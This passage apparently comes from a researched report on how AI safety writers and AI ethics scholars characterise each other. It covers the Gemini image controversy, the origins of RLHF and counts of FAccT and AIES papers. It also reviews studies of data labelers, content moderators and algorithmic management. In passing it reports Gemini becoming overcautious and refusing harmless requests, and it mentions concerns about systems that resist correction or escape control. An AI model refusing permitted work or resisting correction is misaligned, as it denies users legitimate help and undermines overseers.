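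Filing this under "bias metrics" would be a misreading, but Bender doesn't accuse safety writers of it. She objects to a different misreading in *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 blog post, where she corrects people who report her as saying that "AI is a stochastic parrot" (Bender, 2026). The phrase describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning." She points out that the 2021 paper was about language models and used the term "AI" only once.

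She had found these mistakes on social media, where anyone might have made them. None of the scholars discussed here identifies a named safety writer who treats research on bias as only measurement. Casper is a clear counterexample, since he saw discrimination as a matter for courts and regulators. Misreading is therefore the charge with the least direct support.

The complaint about "near-term" is partly that it is inaccurate, since, as Bristow and colleagues observe, bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. The label may also suggest that people who prioritize these problems are shortsighted. "Long-term", by contrast, flatters people who apply it to themselves, and it is probably inaccurate too if AI systems could escape control within a decade.

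"Near-term" also doesn't specify a subject. A reader who learns that ethics scholars study near-term harms still doesn't know whether they study rude chatbots or warehouse surveillance. But Casper used the term while urging his colleagues to show more respect for such work, so the term by itself doesn't prove contempt.

### Money and the meaning of "safety"

Gebru's complaint is mainly about money. Her Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, appeared on November 30, 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Gebru argues that billionaires who fear an AI apocalypse pay for attempts to build "beneficial" artificial general intelligence. Wealthy backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 for this purpose. OpenAI later released the language model GPT-3, other companies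 raced to build bigger models, and the products harmed people in marginalized groups.

Gebru doesn't say that safety writers misdescribe AI ethics. Many of the harms in her article fit the caricature, such as hateful text, stereotypes and disinformation. She also discusses the influence of rich donors and the use of artists' work without consent, but not data labelers, surveillance or energy use. A reader who knew AI ethics only from this article might well think that the field mostly studies bad outputs. Ethics scholars' own writing for the public may be part of the reason safety writers have a narrow picture of the field, since a vile chatbot reply is quicker to explain than how a subcontractor pays its workers.

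Someone reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader referred to "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces." Another thought Gebru was wrong about effective altruism but praised the 2021 paper. That reader described her concerns more fully than her own article did, listing problems that deserved work, such as AI's carbon footprint, the exploitation of people who produce training data, unemployment, and the concentration of power.

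Lazar and Nelson instead tried to widen AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they argued for "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies an AI system together with the larger social systems it belongs to. In their view, making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from those who would use AI for power and profit.

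They were criticizing what safety researchers study, not how those researchers describe AI ethics. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, also tried to bring the two groups together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a two-day meeting he co-organized in November 2023 for safety researchers and those who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

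That same month, Brian Chen, policy director at the research organization Data & Society, advised people who care about AI's present harms to resist the safety label. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen 2023) borrows an argument from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. Murakawa argues that the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" made lawful violence seem legitimate, and that reformers ended up modernizing police departments instead of reducing the violence. Chen fears that "safe AI" will similarly leave activists with audits and reporting rules but no way to challenge constant surveillance or the decline of workers' power.

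Yudkowsky told Semafor that people in the field of AI bias were probably trying to broaden the vocabulary of extinction risk "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts." Nelson favors a broad definition of "safety," but she says the term's meaning has always been broad. Chen would rather his allies avoid the term, so Yudkowsky's guess about a common strategy doesn't fit both of them.

Ethics scholars stereotype AI safety too. Chen says the AI safety community warns about "self-aware machines." This leaves out its research on ordinary failures and misuse (omission) and gets its main worry wrong, since a system needn't be conscious to resist correction (misreading). Readers of Gebru's article could mistake projects funded by effective altruists for the whole field (wrong proportion). Goudarzi (2023) quotes a tweet in which Bender accuses "AI bros" of warning about a monster to distract people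 from "their practices," including data theft and energy use. But many who sign such warnings are academics who run no AI company (misattribution).

### Who was to blame for Gemini

Google's failure with Gemini in February 2024 is the clearest case of people blaming AI ethics for a company's product. According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), Gemini's image generator produced Black founding fathers, a female pope, and gay couples when users asked for straight ones. On February 22, Google stopped it from making pictures of people.

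Google probably caused the fault by applying a correction too widely. Image generators tend to reproduce the imbalances in their training data, and a developer can counteract this by silently adding words to a user's request. As TRPlane explains, a note that the person should be of random gender and ethnicity improves a request for someone walking a dog in a park but ruins one for the men who signed the US Constitution. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, admitted that the company had not allowed for cases where variety was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

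The correction didn't work consistently. Shortly before the shutdown, a reporter for The Washington Post (2024) asked Gemini for pictures of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer and a teacher, among others, and got White people.

Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational," and the New York Post accused Google of being "woke." Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that the confusion over the word "safety" benefits "people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Mitchell reports that some critics called the field of AI ethics an embarrassment, but she doesn't name them. Neither Musk nor Solana is an AI safety researcher, so the case shows that misattribution happens, but not that safety writers are responsible for it.

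Mitchell answered in TIME that Google had failed to apply the lessons of AI ethics. She argues that before a company releases a system, it should work out how people are likely to use it and how they might misuse it, and design for each kind of use. Requests for historical scenes were easy to foresee, but Google treated every request alike. Mitchell suspects that the people best able to anticipate such uses had too little power in the company.

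Any field can claim after a failure that somebody applied its lessons badly, but Mitchell's defense is stronger because the lesson was already in print. The 2021 paper says that, in work on synthetic human behavior, downstream effects "need to be understood and modeled in order to block foreseeable harm." Bender believes Mitchell contributed both this insight and its wording.

But Mitchell had no inside knowledge of Gemini. Google had fired her years earlier, and she acknowledges that part of her account is a guess. She also credits the developers with anticipating that the system might show too many white people. Ethics researchers had done much to publicize that problem. Their work probably influenced what Google tried to fix, but Google's own staff chose the method and released the product.

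Mitchell thinks they concentrated on this problem because an all-white set of pictures was an obvious publicity risk. mathbabe's blog post *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024) also attributes the failure to fear of embarrassment.

### Who made chatbots inoffensive

Safety writers who blame AI ethicists for prim chatbots are at least partly blaming the wrong field, because safety researchers had a large part in developing the methods that companies use to keep chatbots polite. One of the most important is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its replies. Christiano, who later worried that the public would confuse alignment with inoffensiveness, was the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on the method, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, published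 a paper on using it to train "a helpful and harmless assistant." This history fits Krueger's recollection that early alignment work targeted bias.

The division isn't clean, because technology companies have also employed ethics teams. Mitchell ran one at Google, and Semafor reports that Google later moved 90% of another, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its trust and safety department. Outsiders could reasonably suppose that such teams decide what a chatbot may say. Executives also have their own reasons for caution. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, whose author finds chatbots too censorious, recalls that ChatGPT once made a picture of a teddy bear and then refused to show it. The column attributes such caution to companies' fear of being held responsible for whatever their models produce.

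Ethics scholars have studied the same training methods with attention to the workers involved. Bender's encyclopedia article treats human feedback as labor, part of an industry that often pays low wages for insecure work. The workers with post-traumatic stress disorder mentioned in the 2023 statement had been filtering the output of generative systems. These scholars ask who had to read offensive material to make a chatbot polite, and what the company paid them.

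## Counts of what ethics conferences publish

Quotations from a few scholars can't show whether research on the workers behind a polite chatbot is common or rare in AI ethics. Counts of papers are better evidence. Since 2022, several teams have coded papers from FAccT and AIES by reading all or part of each paper and assigning it to one or more categories. The results can show whether safety writers get the field's proportions wrong, and whether the topics they allegedly leave out make up a substantial part of it.

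Three of the teams counted topics, and fairness ranked first or second each time. But its share varies widely because the teams chose different papers and sorted them into different categories.

### Fairness in FAccT's first four years

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, coded by topic the 224 papers that the conference published from 2018 to 2021, 38 of them only as extended abstracts. They started with fairness, accountability and transparency, the three topics in the conference's name. After a trial on a fifth of the papers, they added long-term impact, which covered subjects such as feedback loops, polarization and disinformation, but not loss of control over AI. A last category covered other subjects, such as privacy. Two of the researchers coded the full texts and gave each paper every code that fit.

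| Topic | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | 155 |
| Transparency | 26% | 58 |
| Accountability | 26% | 58 |
| Long-term impact | 17% | 38 |
| Other topics | 31% | 69 |

The percentages add up to 169, so the average paper had about 1.7 topics. A safety writer who says these papers were mostly about fairness and an ethics scholar who says a quarter of them were about accountability are therefore both right.

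The table doesn't show how many papers were about fairness alone. About 69 papers had no fairness code, and the coders assigned the other four topics about 223 times. If each of the 69 papers had just one topic, 154 assignments would remain for the 155 fairness papers, almost enough to give each a second topic. But the 69 papers could also have accounted for all 223 assignments, at three or four topics each, and then all 155 fairness papers would have been about fairness alone. The true number is probably between these extremes.

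The details support the safety writers more than the totals do. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes for different social groups, and few were about whether procedures were fair. A quarter of the papers dealt with accountability, but this research mostly proposed technical auditing tools or standards for the industry to adopt. According to Laufer and colleagues, it was "largely silent" on regulation and on ways to enforce compliance.

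Some researchers also used the same few datasets. Of the 75 papers with ready-made datasets, 14 used Adult Income, which comes from US census records, 13 used COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and a commercial program's scores for their risk of reoffending, and eight used German Credit, which describes loan applicants. Together, the three datasets appeared in at most 35 papers, or 16% of all the papers counted. Heavier reliance on them would have supported the view that the field only measures bias, because anyone can download them and compare fairness metrics without doing research in a court or a bank.

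Laufer and colleagues disclosed that three of the five had long been involved with FAccT and that the team began the study convinced the conference needed a wider range of topics. They therefore checked their coding with software that groups words that often occur together into topics and treats each paper as a mixture of them. People still had to choose the number of topics and name them. Four of the 22 topics concerned fairness. Fairness and machine learning dominated the 186 full-length papers.

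The software also detected growth in legal, social-science and ethical work over the four years, and accountability became more prominent every year. A map of citations between papers had a large cluster for fairness in machine learning and another that combined social science, ethics and accountability. A safety writer's impression of FAccT from 2018 would have been outdated by 2021.

The team also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers. Only 60 answered, a response rate of 6.5%, and people with strong complaints may have been more likely to reply. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. Some criticized narrow technical definitions of fairness, and one could not recall a FAccT paper unrelated to machine learning. Others complained instead that colleagues treated engineers with disdain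 or preferred criticism to building anything.

Respondents to the questionnaire suggested values for FAccT to take up in future, including sustainability, privacy and safety. Some also wanted more attention to power and capitalism. Sixty volunteers aren't a representative sample of the field, but their answers suggest that even insiders thought the conference was neglecting some of the topics that safety writers are accused of ignoring.

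These results are dated, because all the papers predate ChatGPT and FAccT's total has since passed 900 papers. The study also can't settle the matter for all five disputed topics, because it coded surveillance as "other", along with privacy and profiling, and had no code for labor or the environment.

### Whether papers name who is harmed

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined how researchers write about the people whom AI harms. They annotated 526 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to 2021, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each. They scored the papers on three dimensions:

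- **Concreteness.** A paper is concrete if it discusses a real application, particular people or a specific social setting. It is abstract if it relies on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematics without such a context.
- **Disparity.** This is a measure of how far a paper deals with disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The score is "strong" if that is the paper's main subject, "medium" or "weak" if it gets less attention, and "agnostic" if the paper doesn't mention it. A fifth label, "inadequate," is for papers that treat the subject naively or might make inequality worse.
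- **Explicitness.** Papers that mention disparate impact are explicit if they name the groups affected and implicit if they don't.

A proof that two fairness metrics conflict would count as abstract. A study showing how one bank's software rejects Black applicants would count as concrete, strong and explicit. A paper on data centers' electricity use could be concrete but agnostic, so a paper can have a low disparity score and still be about society.

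The share of concrete papers rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. Over the whole period, 40% of papers mentioned no disparate impact, but the yearly figure fell from 61% to 29%. The share of papers that scored medium or strong rose from 12% to 37%. Race and gender were by far the most common categories that papers used to name the groups affected.

Almost all of this change took place at AIES:

| | 2018 | 2021 |
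|---|---|---|
| AIES: concrete papers | 38% | 64% |
| FAccT: concrete papers | 56% | 54% |
| AIES: no disparate impact mentioned | 70% | 34% |
| FAccT: no disparate impact mentioned | 12% | 22% |

FAccT's 2018 percentages come from only 16 papers, so its apparent decline means little. The early AIES figures may partly reflect the mixture of communities at that conference. Its first program covered superhuman intelligence and machines that resist correction, and papers on these subjects would probably have counted as abstract and agnostic. Some of the abstraction that Birhane and colleagues criticize may therefore have come from work that people now call AI safety.

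Birhane and colleagues' case study of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, bears on the charge of misreading, which is that safety writers mistake research on institutions for mere measurement. The news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in 2016, and ethics researchers have cited it ever since. The case study found that many of them mentioned the investigation only briefly, then tried to make such predictions fairer. Most did not ask how the data had been collected, why society regards some people as more likely to offend than others, or whether a better algorithm would help the people it scores.

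Among the exceptions, one team studied racial bias in arrest records, and another designed an auditing toolkit with help from community organizers. Still, ethics scholars themselves were saying that much bias research went no further than measurement. A safety writer who describes those COMPAS papers as exercises in measurement hasn't misread them, but that description doesn't fit all bias research.

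Two annotators labeled 91% of the papers in Birhane and colleagues' study, and they agreed closely. But the labeling scheme reflects the team's view of good ethics research, and the team openly prefers work that challenges existing power. They labeled one paper inadequate because its authors gave little thought to racism in the criminal justice system. The authors had worked with the Los Angeles city attorney's office to predict who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could prepare to help them. Another reader might have praised the authors for finding a humane use for prediction.

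The scheme also fit some subjects poorly. Birhane and colleagues considered a paper on China's social credit system compelling and clearly part of AI ethics, but they had trouble scoring it. They said it didn't match the "fairness" template that most papers at the two conferences seemed to follow. Their difficulty is evidence that fairness set the pattern for much of the field, and that a coding scheme based on it can miss research on state power.

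Narrow research on bias also appears at general AI conferences. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of work, reports that researchers often conceive of bias narrowly and focus on gender. Its sources included FAccT as well as NeurIPS and AAAI, two much larger general AI conferences. A safety writer who knows bias research mainly from NeurIPS may therefore be judging AI ethics by machine learning research.

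### When governance comes first

Fairness was no longer the most common theme when Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, chose papers by keyword. They searched four conferences for "human-centered AI," "ethical AI" and "responsible AI," with "AI" both abbreviated and spelled out. After removing irrelevant results, they had 164 papers. They drew themes from the papers instead of fixing a list beforehand, and a paper could have more than one.

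| Theme | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 | 57% |
| Fairness | 71 | 43% |
| Explainability | 41 | 25% |
| Human flourishing | 23 | 14% |
| Privacy | 19 | 12% |
| Security | 10 | 6% |

The search terms probably explain much of the result. A researcher who writes about corporate guidelines is likely to use the phrase "responsible AI," because companies such as Google and Microsoft use it, while a mathematician who proves a theorem about equal error rates has less reason to. The sample also includes only 62 papers from FAccT and AIES, a small fraction of what those conferences had published. The other 102 came from CHI and CSCW, two older conferences on how people use computers.

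The "governance" category was broad. It included guidelines for developers and tools for auditing, but also a study of how many professors receive money from large technology companies, which an ethics scholar might call research on corporate power. The six themes include neither labor nor the environment. Tahaei and colleagues thought the field concentrated too much on governance and fairness and recommended more work on privacy, security, explainability and human flourishing.

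Keywords can also make a field look more technical than it is. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found 241 FAccT and AIES papers containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 for analysis. They conclude that research on the subject often emphasizes technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. They left out papers that discuss the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modeling it. This rule suits a study of how researchers measure trustworthiness, but it also removes many papers that a sociologist or a lawyer might write.

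### Sixty kinds of risk

The fullest recent count is by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who tried to include everything the two conferences had published since 2018. The latest version of their study includes 1,775 ethics papers (942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES), five more than in March 2026. They compare these with 1,780 papers on AI safety.

They developed their categories over three rounds, ending with 60 ethics risks in six groups and a separate list of 56 safety risks. One of them then coded every paper twice, once with the list for the paper's own field and once with both lists combined. The papers came in random order, and the computer shuffled the categories each time to avoid favoring those at the top of the screen.

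Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity form by far the largest of the six groups, with almost half of all the ethics risk codes. The largest specific risk is bias in automated decisions, which the table shows beside some of the others. The published counts don't separate ethics papers from any safety papers that received an ethics code, so the percentages are upper limits.

| Specific risk | Papers | Share of ethics papers, at most |
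|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | 47% |
| Lack of suitable ways to measure fairness | 319 | 18% |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | 9% |
| Missing or unhelpful explanations of decisions | 152 | 9% |
| Weak data protection rules | 107 | 6% |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | 75 | 4% |
| Mass data collection | 74 | 4% |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | 22 | 1% |
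| Abuse of crowdworkers and data labelers | 16 | 1% |
| Energy use and carbon emissions | 14 | 1% |
| Hate speech and harassment with language models | 1 | 0.1% |

Bias is more than five times as common as gaps in accountability, but it doesn't account for a majority of the papers. The whole discrimination group is larger, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't publish its share of the ethics papers. Their figures for smaller sets of papers add up to about 1,270 papers with a code from the group, across both fields. Even if all of these were ethics papers, more than a quarter of the ethics collection would have no such code.

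Even fewer papers cover bias metrics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also coded the solutions that researchers study or propose, using another 79 categories. They counted 370 papers on fairness metrics (at most 21% of the collection), 453 on the sources of bias, and 290 on designing systems together with affected communities. Many ethics researchers who study bias therefore do something besides measure it.

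Offensive outputs hardly appear in these counts. One paper was coded for hate speech and harassment with language models, and 15 proposed ways to detect hate speech. The largest risk group has "toxicity" in its name, but none of its specific categories mentions toxic or offensive language. The 113 papers coded for biased data generation may include some on rude chatbots, but even if all 113 were about them, they would make up only about 6% of the ethics papers. The counts give safety writers reasonable support for presenting bias as the field's main topic, but almost none for giving offensive outputs the same prominence.

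Governance and accountability are prominent among the proposed solutions:

- 169 papers had a code for law and regulation, which gives three European Union laws as examples
- 167 dealt with documentation and standards
- 153 dealt with audits
- 119 dealt with risk classification and impact assessments
- 72 dealt with redress and liability

A paper can appear in more than one line, so adding the numbers would count some papers twice. The numbers suggest that the near silence on regulation that Laufer and colleagues described has ended. Accountability is a sizable part of what the two conferences publish, so a description of AI ethics that leaves it out is incomplete.

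Four risks concern work (worker surveillance, abuse of data labelers, unemployment or falling wages, and loss of skills), and together they have 62 codes. Among the solutions, labor and crowdwork conditions have 59. Four environmental risks have 35 codes. Labor is therefore a subject of at most about 3.5% of papers at these two conferences, and the environment of at most about 2%. Sixty papers on labor is a real body of research, but a one-sentence description of FAccT and AIES could leave it out without badly misrepresenting the proportions.

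None of the 56 safety risks is about working conditions or environmental damage, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that both subjects are far more prominent in ethics papers. They found words such as "injustice" and "recourse," and references to facial recognition, almost only in the ethics collection. Ethics researchers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold people to account, while safety researchers are more concerned with making systems technically reliable.

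### How the coding affects the counts

The studies differ in how much of each paper the coders read and in how many people did the coding:

| Study | Papers | Text read | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 224 from FAccT | Full text | Two |
| Birhane and colleagues | 526 from FAccT and AIES | Abstract, introduction, conclusion or discussion | Two for 91% of papers |
| Tahaei and colleagues | 164 from four conferences | Full papers | Two, who divided the papers between them |
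| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,775 ethics papers | Title and abstract | One |

Authors put their main result in the abstract, so coders who read only abstracts will miss secondary topics. For example, a study of biased hiring software may also spend ten pages on how managers monitor the people they hire, but if the abstract leaves that out, coders will count the paper only as research on bias. Coding from abstracts probably makes the field look narrower than it is, although nobody has measured by how much.

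Using a single annotator is also a problem, because there is no second coder to check for agreement. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of papers on which two coders agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two coders each give 90% of papers a fairness code. They would agree on 82% of papers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

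Birhane and colleagues reported kappas above 0.9 on all three of their dimensions. Mehrotra and colleagues, whose coding required finer judgments, reported an average of 0.62 on the quarter of their papers that they checked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no such figure for their risk codes and acknowledge that they lacked the time and resources to compare the annotations with an independent judgment.

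Mistakes would matter much more for small categories than for large ones. If the annotator overlooked labor in 2% of the ethics papers, the count would miss about 35 papers, and adding them would raise the total for labor by more than half. The same number of errors would change the count for bias by about 4%. The ranking at the top of the list is therefore fairly reliable, unlike the exact number of papers on labor or the environment.

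The counts also depend on which venues are included, since a sociologist who interviews data labelers may publish at CHI, at CSCW or in a journal. Tahaei and colleagues found that CHI and CSCW covered a somewhat broader range of themes than the two ethics conferences.

The categories cause the most trouble, because one study can fit several of them. For example, a study of a police department's use of face recognition might find that the system misidentifies Black people more often than White people, that officers can search for anyone without permission, and that the company refuses to disclose how accurate its product is. That study would concern bias, surveillance, accountability and corporate secrecy.

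Laufer and colleagues could have coded this study under fairness, accountability and "other," and they recorded policing separately as an area of application. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a category for worker surveillance but none for police surveillance, so the annotator would have had to use a related category, such as mass data collection, or leave the surveillance uncoded. The study would fit most easily under bias in automated decisions. A researcher who later searched their data for papers on police surveillance could overlook it.

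Tahaei and colleagues faced a similar choice with a study of child maltreatment decisions, in which staff working with an algorithm made fewer racially biased decisions than the algorithm did alone. They discuss the study under fairness, but it is also about how a public agency makes decisions, as the Allegheny County study was.

Categories can also overstate how much work is about bias by including other topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's discrimination group includes moral dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five people, as well as differences in morality between cultures and whose moral views a system should follow. Together with two related categories, these topics account for 232 of the group's 2,028 codes.

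Some topics don't clearly belong to either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list deepfakes and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) as risks in both ethics and safety. They treat toxicity and hate speech as ethics topics, but Roytburg and Miller classified harmful outputs as a safety topic. A paper on an abusive chatbot could therefore count as ethics in one study and as safety in the other.

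## Research on labor and environmental cost

At FAccT and AIES, papers on bias outnumber papers on data labelers or on energy use by more than fifty to one. But much of the research on labor and the environment appears elsewhere. The count also doesn't show what the researchers found, or whether a reader who equates AI ethics with bias metrics could have predicted the findings.

### The people who prepare the data

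Data work is the human labor that goes into building and running AI systems. Before a self-driving car can recognize pedestrians, people must mark them in a huge number of traffic pictures. Other workers check a system's answers, or do jobs that software does badly, such as deciding whether a social media post is offensive. Companies usually buy this labor through online platforms or subcontractors. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2021 estimate that data workers on platforms earn $3.30 an hour on average, less than half what online freelancers earn.

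Casilli and colleagues studied who does this work and why. Between 2018 and 2023, they collected almost 2,000 questionnaires in four countries and interviewed workers in each.

| Country | Questionnaires | Who does the work | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 | Two-thirds men, over half with degrees | Main income for three-quarters |
| Brazil | 477 | Almost two-thirds women | Only income for about a third |
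| Madagascar | 296 | Over two-thirds men, three-quarters with higher education | A job at a small company, with about half the pay as a performance bonus |
| France | 909 | Mostly women, often with children | Extra income for over two-thirds |

In Venezuela, economic collapse had pushed engineers and other graduates onto the platforms, which at least paid in hard currency. Power cuts and old computers caused mistakes, and workers could lose their pay for a task they got wrong. In Madagascar, French startups hired local companies and closely controlled the work, without the obligations French law places on employers. Platforms in France advertised data work as a fun hobby, but more than one in five of the French workers lived below the poverty line.

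Casilli and colleagues conclude that AI companies find cheap labor wherever people are at a disadvantage, whether they are most of a country or one group within it. Many Venezuelans accepted the work because it paid better than local jobs. The percentages are only rough guides to each country, because the surveys covered workers from particular platforms and companies and took place years apart.

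Some American data workers also struggle. Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) describes a survey of 160 workers whose median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The union wants to recruit these workers, so it has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad.

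Companies give a more favorable account. According to the news agency AFP, OpenAI says it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair pay and workplace safety. The National's *An Oxford Economics report* (2025) covers a study that Scale AI, a data-labeling company, commissioned. Scale AI said the results confirmed that its contributors are "highly skilled people." Casilli and colleagues would agree that the workers are skilled, but they object that employers don't pay for those skills.

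### What moderators see and sign

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos are acceptable, which can mean looking at torture or child abuse. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues studied the contracts behind this work in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (FAccT 2026). Five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had worked for Sama and Teleperformance, outsourcing companies whose clients include Meta. The moderators wanted copies of their contracts and confidentiality agreements, which the companies had not given them.

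European privacy law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. The researchers argued that this right also protects workers in Africa if their employer moves personal data into or out of the European Union. Both companies initially answered that Kenyan law applied, and Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link. After several months of requests, four of the five workers had received a contract or letter of appointment, and two had also received their confidentiality agreements.

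The documents gave little information about the job. Teleperformance told one moderator that the job was translation, then hired the worker as a "Swahili customer service representative." Sama's description of another worker's duties did not mention content moderation or traumatic material. Sama renewed one contract for just one week. Its confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and operations, and lasted for five years after a worker left. A moderator could therefore fear legal action for telling a union organizer about working hours.

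Tighanimine and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept, and its five workers can't represent a whole industry. Its strength is that the evidence came from the employers' own files. The researchers compare their method to audits of biased algorithms, though they audited an employer rather than an algorithm.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of content moderation on mental health. It surveyed 166 moderators outside the United States, mostly in Asia and Latin America, and also studied 45 American workers, a mix of moderators, data labelers and tech-support staff. About 26% of the surveyed moderators had scores that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had scores that suggested depression. In the American group, moderators were about eight times as likely as the other workers to have a current mood disorder,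 though the small sample makes that ratio imprecise.

Distressed moderators might be more willing to answer such surveys, but this is less of a concern for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, which covers 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Gauthier and colleagues say its results matched those of an earlier survey in which 53% of moderators reported clinical-level distress. They also found more depression among moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellness. They recommend limits on daily exposure and a more supportive workplace, which depend on management decisions rather than toxicity filters.

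### When software sets the pay

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay workers. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined what happened to British Uber drivers after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Until then, Uber had based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed 25% of each fare. Under the new system, software calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and the driver doesn't see the fare.

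Drivers used their legal right to their own data, as the African moderators later did. The researchers combined records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips. They compared the year before the change with the year after and adjusted for inflation:

- Average hourly pay, counting the time drivers spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 to £19.06.
- Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour.
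- Uber's median share of the fare rose to 29%. The mean stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's statement that its average cut hadn't changed.

Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Over a longer period, the amount it kept for each hour a driver spent on a job rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, before its other costs.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether experienced drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. They trained a statistical model on each year's trips, using more than 60 facts such as distance and time of day, and tested it on the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, so the patterns it had learned no longer predicted pay. The model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may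 be able to learn the new system.

The study can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The drivers had also signed up with an organization that helps gig workers, and some may have done so because they already had problems with Uber. The paper is heavily quantitative, but Binns and colleagues worked with drivers to choose what to measure, deliberately avoided ready-made metrics from fairness research, and reported no bias metrics.

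Office workers face algorithmic management too. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analyzed 200 Reddit posts about workplace monitoring and interviewed ten people. One had taught English online under software that counted her smiles and flagged her when she looked away from the camera to pick up a prop. Bad scores could reduce her pay. Another worker avoided bathroom breaks because the time didn't count as work. Some people thought some monitoring was useful for training. The researchers acknowledge that the word "surveillance" in their advertisement may have attracted critics. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, also cites research that found benefits, such as a greater sense of safety among women who do gig work.

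Employers can use the same tools against unions. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied 142 documents about organizing campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and found examples of digital surveillance at all three. They didn't search for the employers' accounts, and Reiber had taken part in the Boston campaign. The study is better evidence of what such tools can do than of how often employers use them against unions.

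### Labor research outside the ethics conferences

The studies of office monitoring and union campaigns appeared at CSCW and CHI, so a count limited to FAccT and AIES would miss both. It would also miss much other labor research. For *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) searched nine human-computer interaction venues, including CHI and CSCW but neither ethics conference, and found 483 papers with "labor" or "labour" in the title or abstract. Removing papers that used the word only in passing, as in "labor-intensive," left 223. A second search for words such as "worker" and "employer" added 90, for a total of 313, about five times the number of labor codes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded at the two ethics conferences.

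The comparison is rough because Qin and Cheon included labor of every kind, and some of the papers they included concern London bus drivers or the women who once assembled computer memory by hand. A safety writer could fairly say that such work isn't AI ethics. That objection doesn't apply to *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two Indian annotation centers where workers labeled training data, checked model outputs and sometimes did a job the AI couldn't finish. It also doesn't apply to *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), for which researchers spent eight months with people in Bangladesh who do data work for AI through online platforms.

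Qin and Cheon's review shows that research on labor is much more plentiful than the conference counts suggest. A safety writer who reads only FAccT would have an honest reason for underestimating it. The review can't show whether labor is a bigger topic than bias in human-computer interaction, because Qin and Cheon didn't count papers on bias.

### From training runs to single prompts

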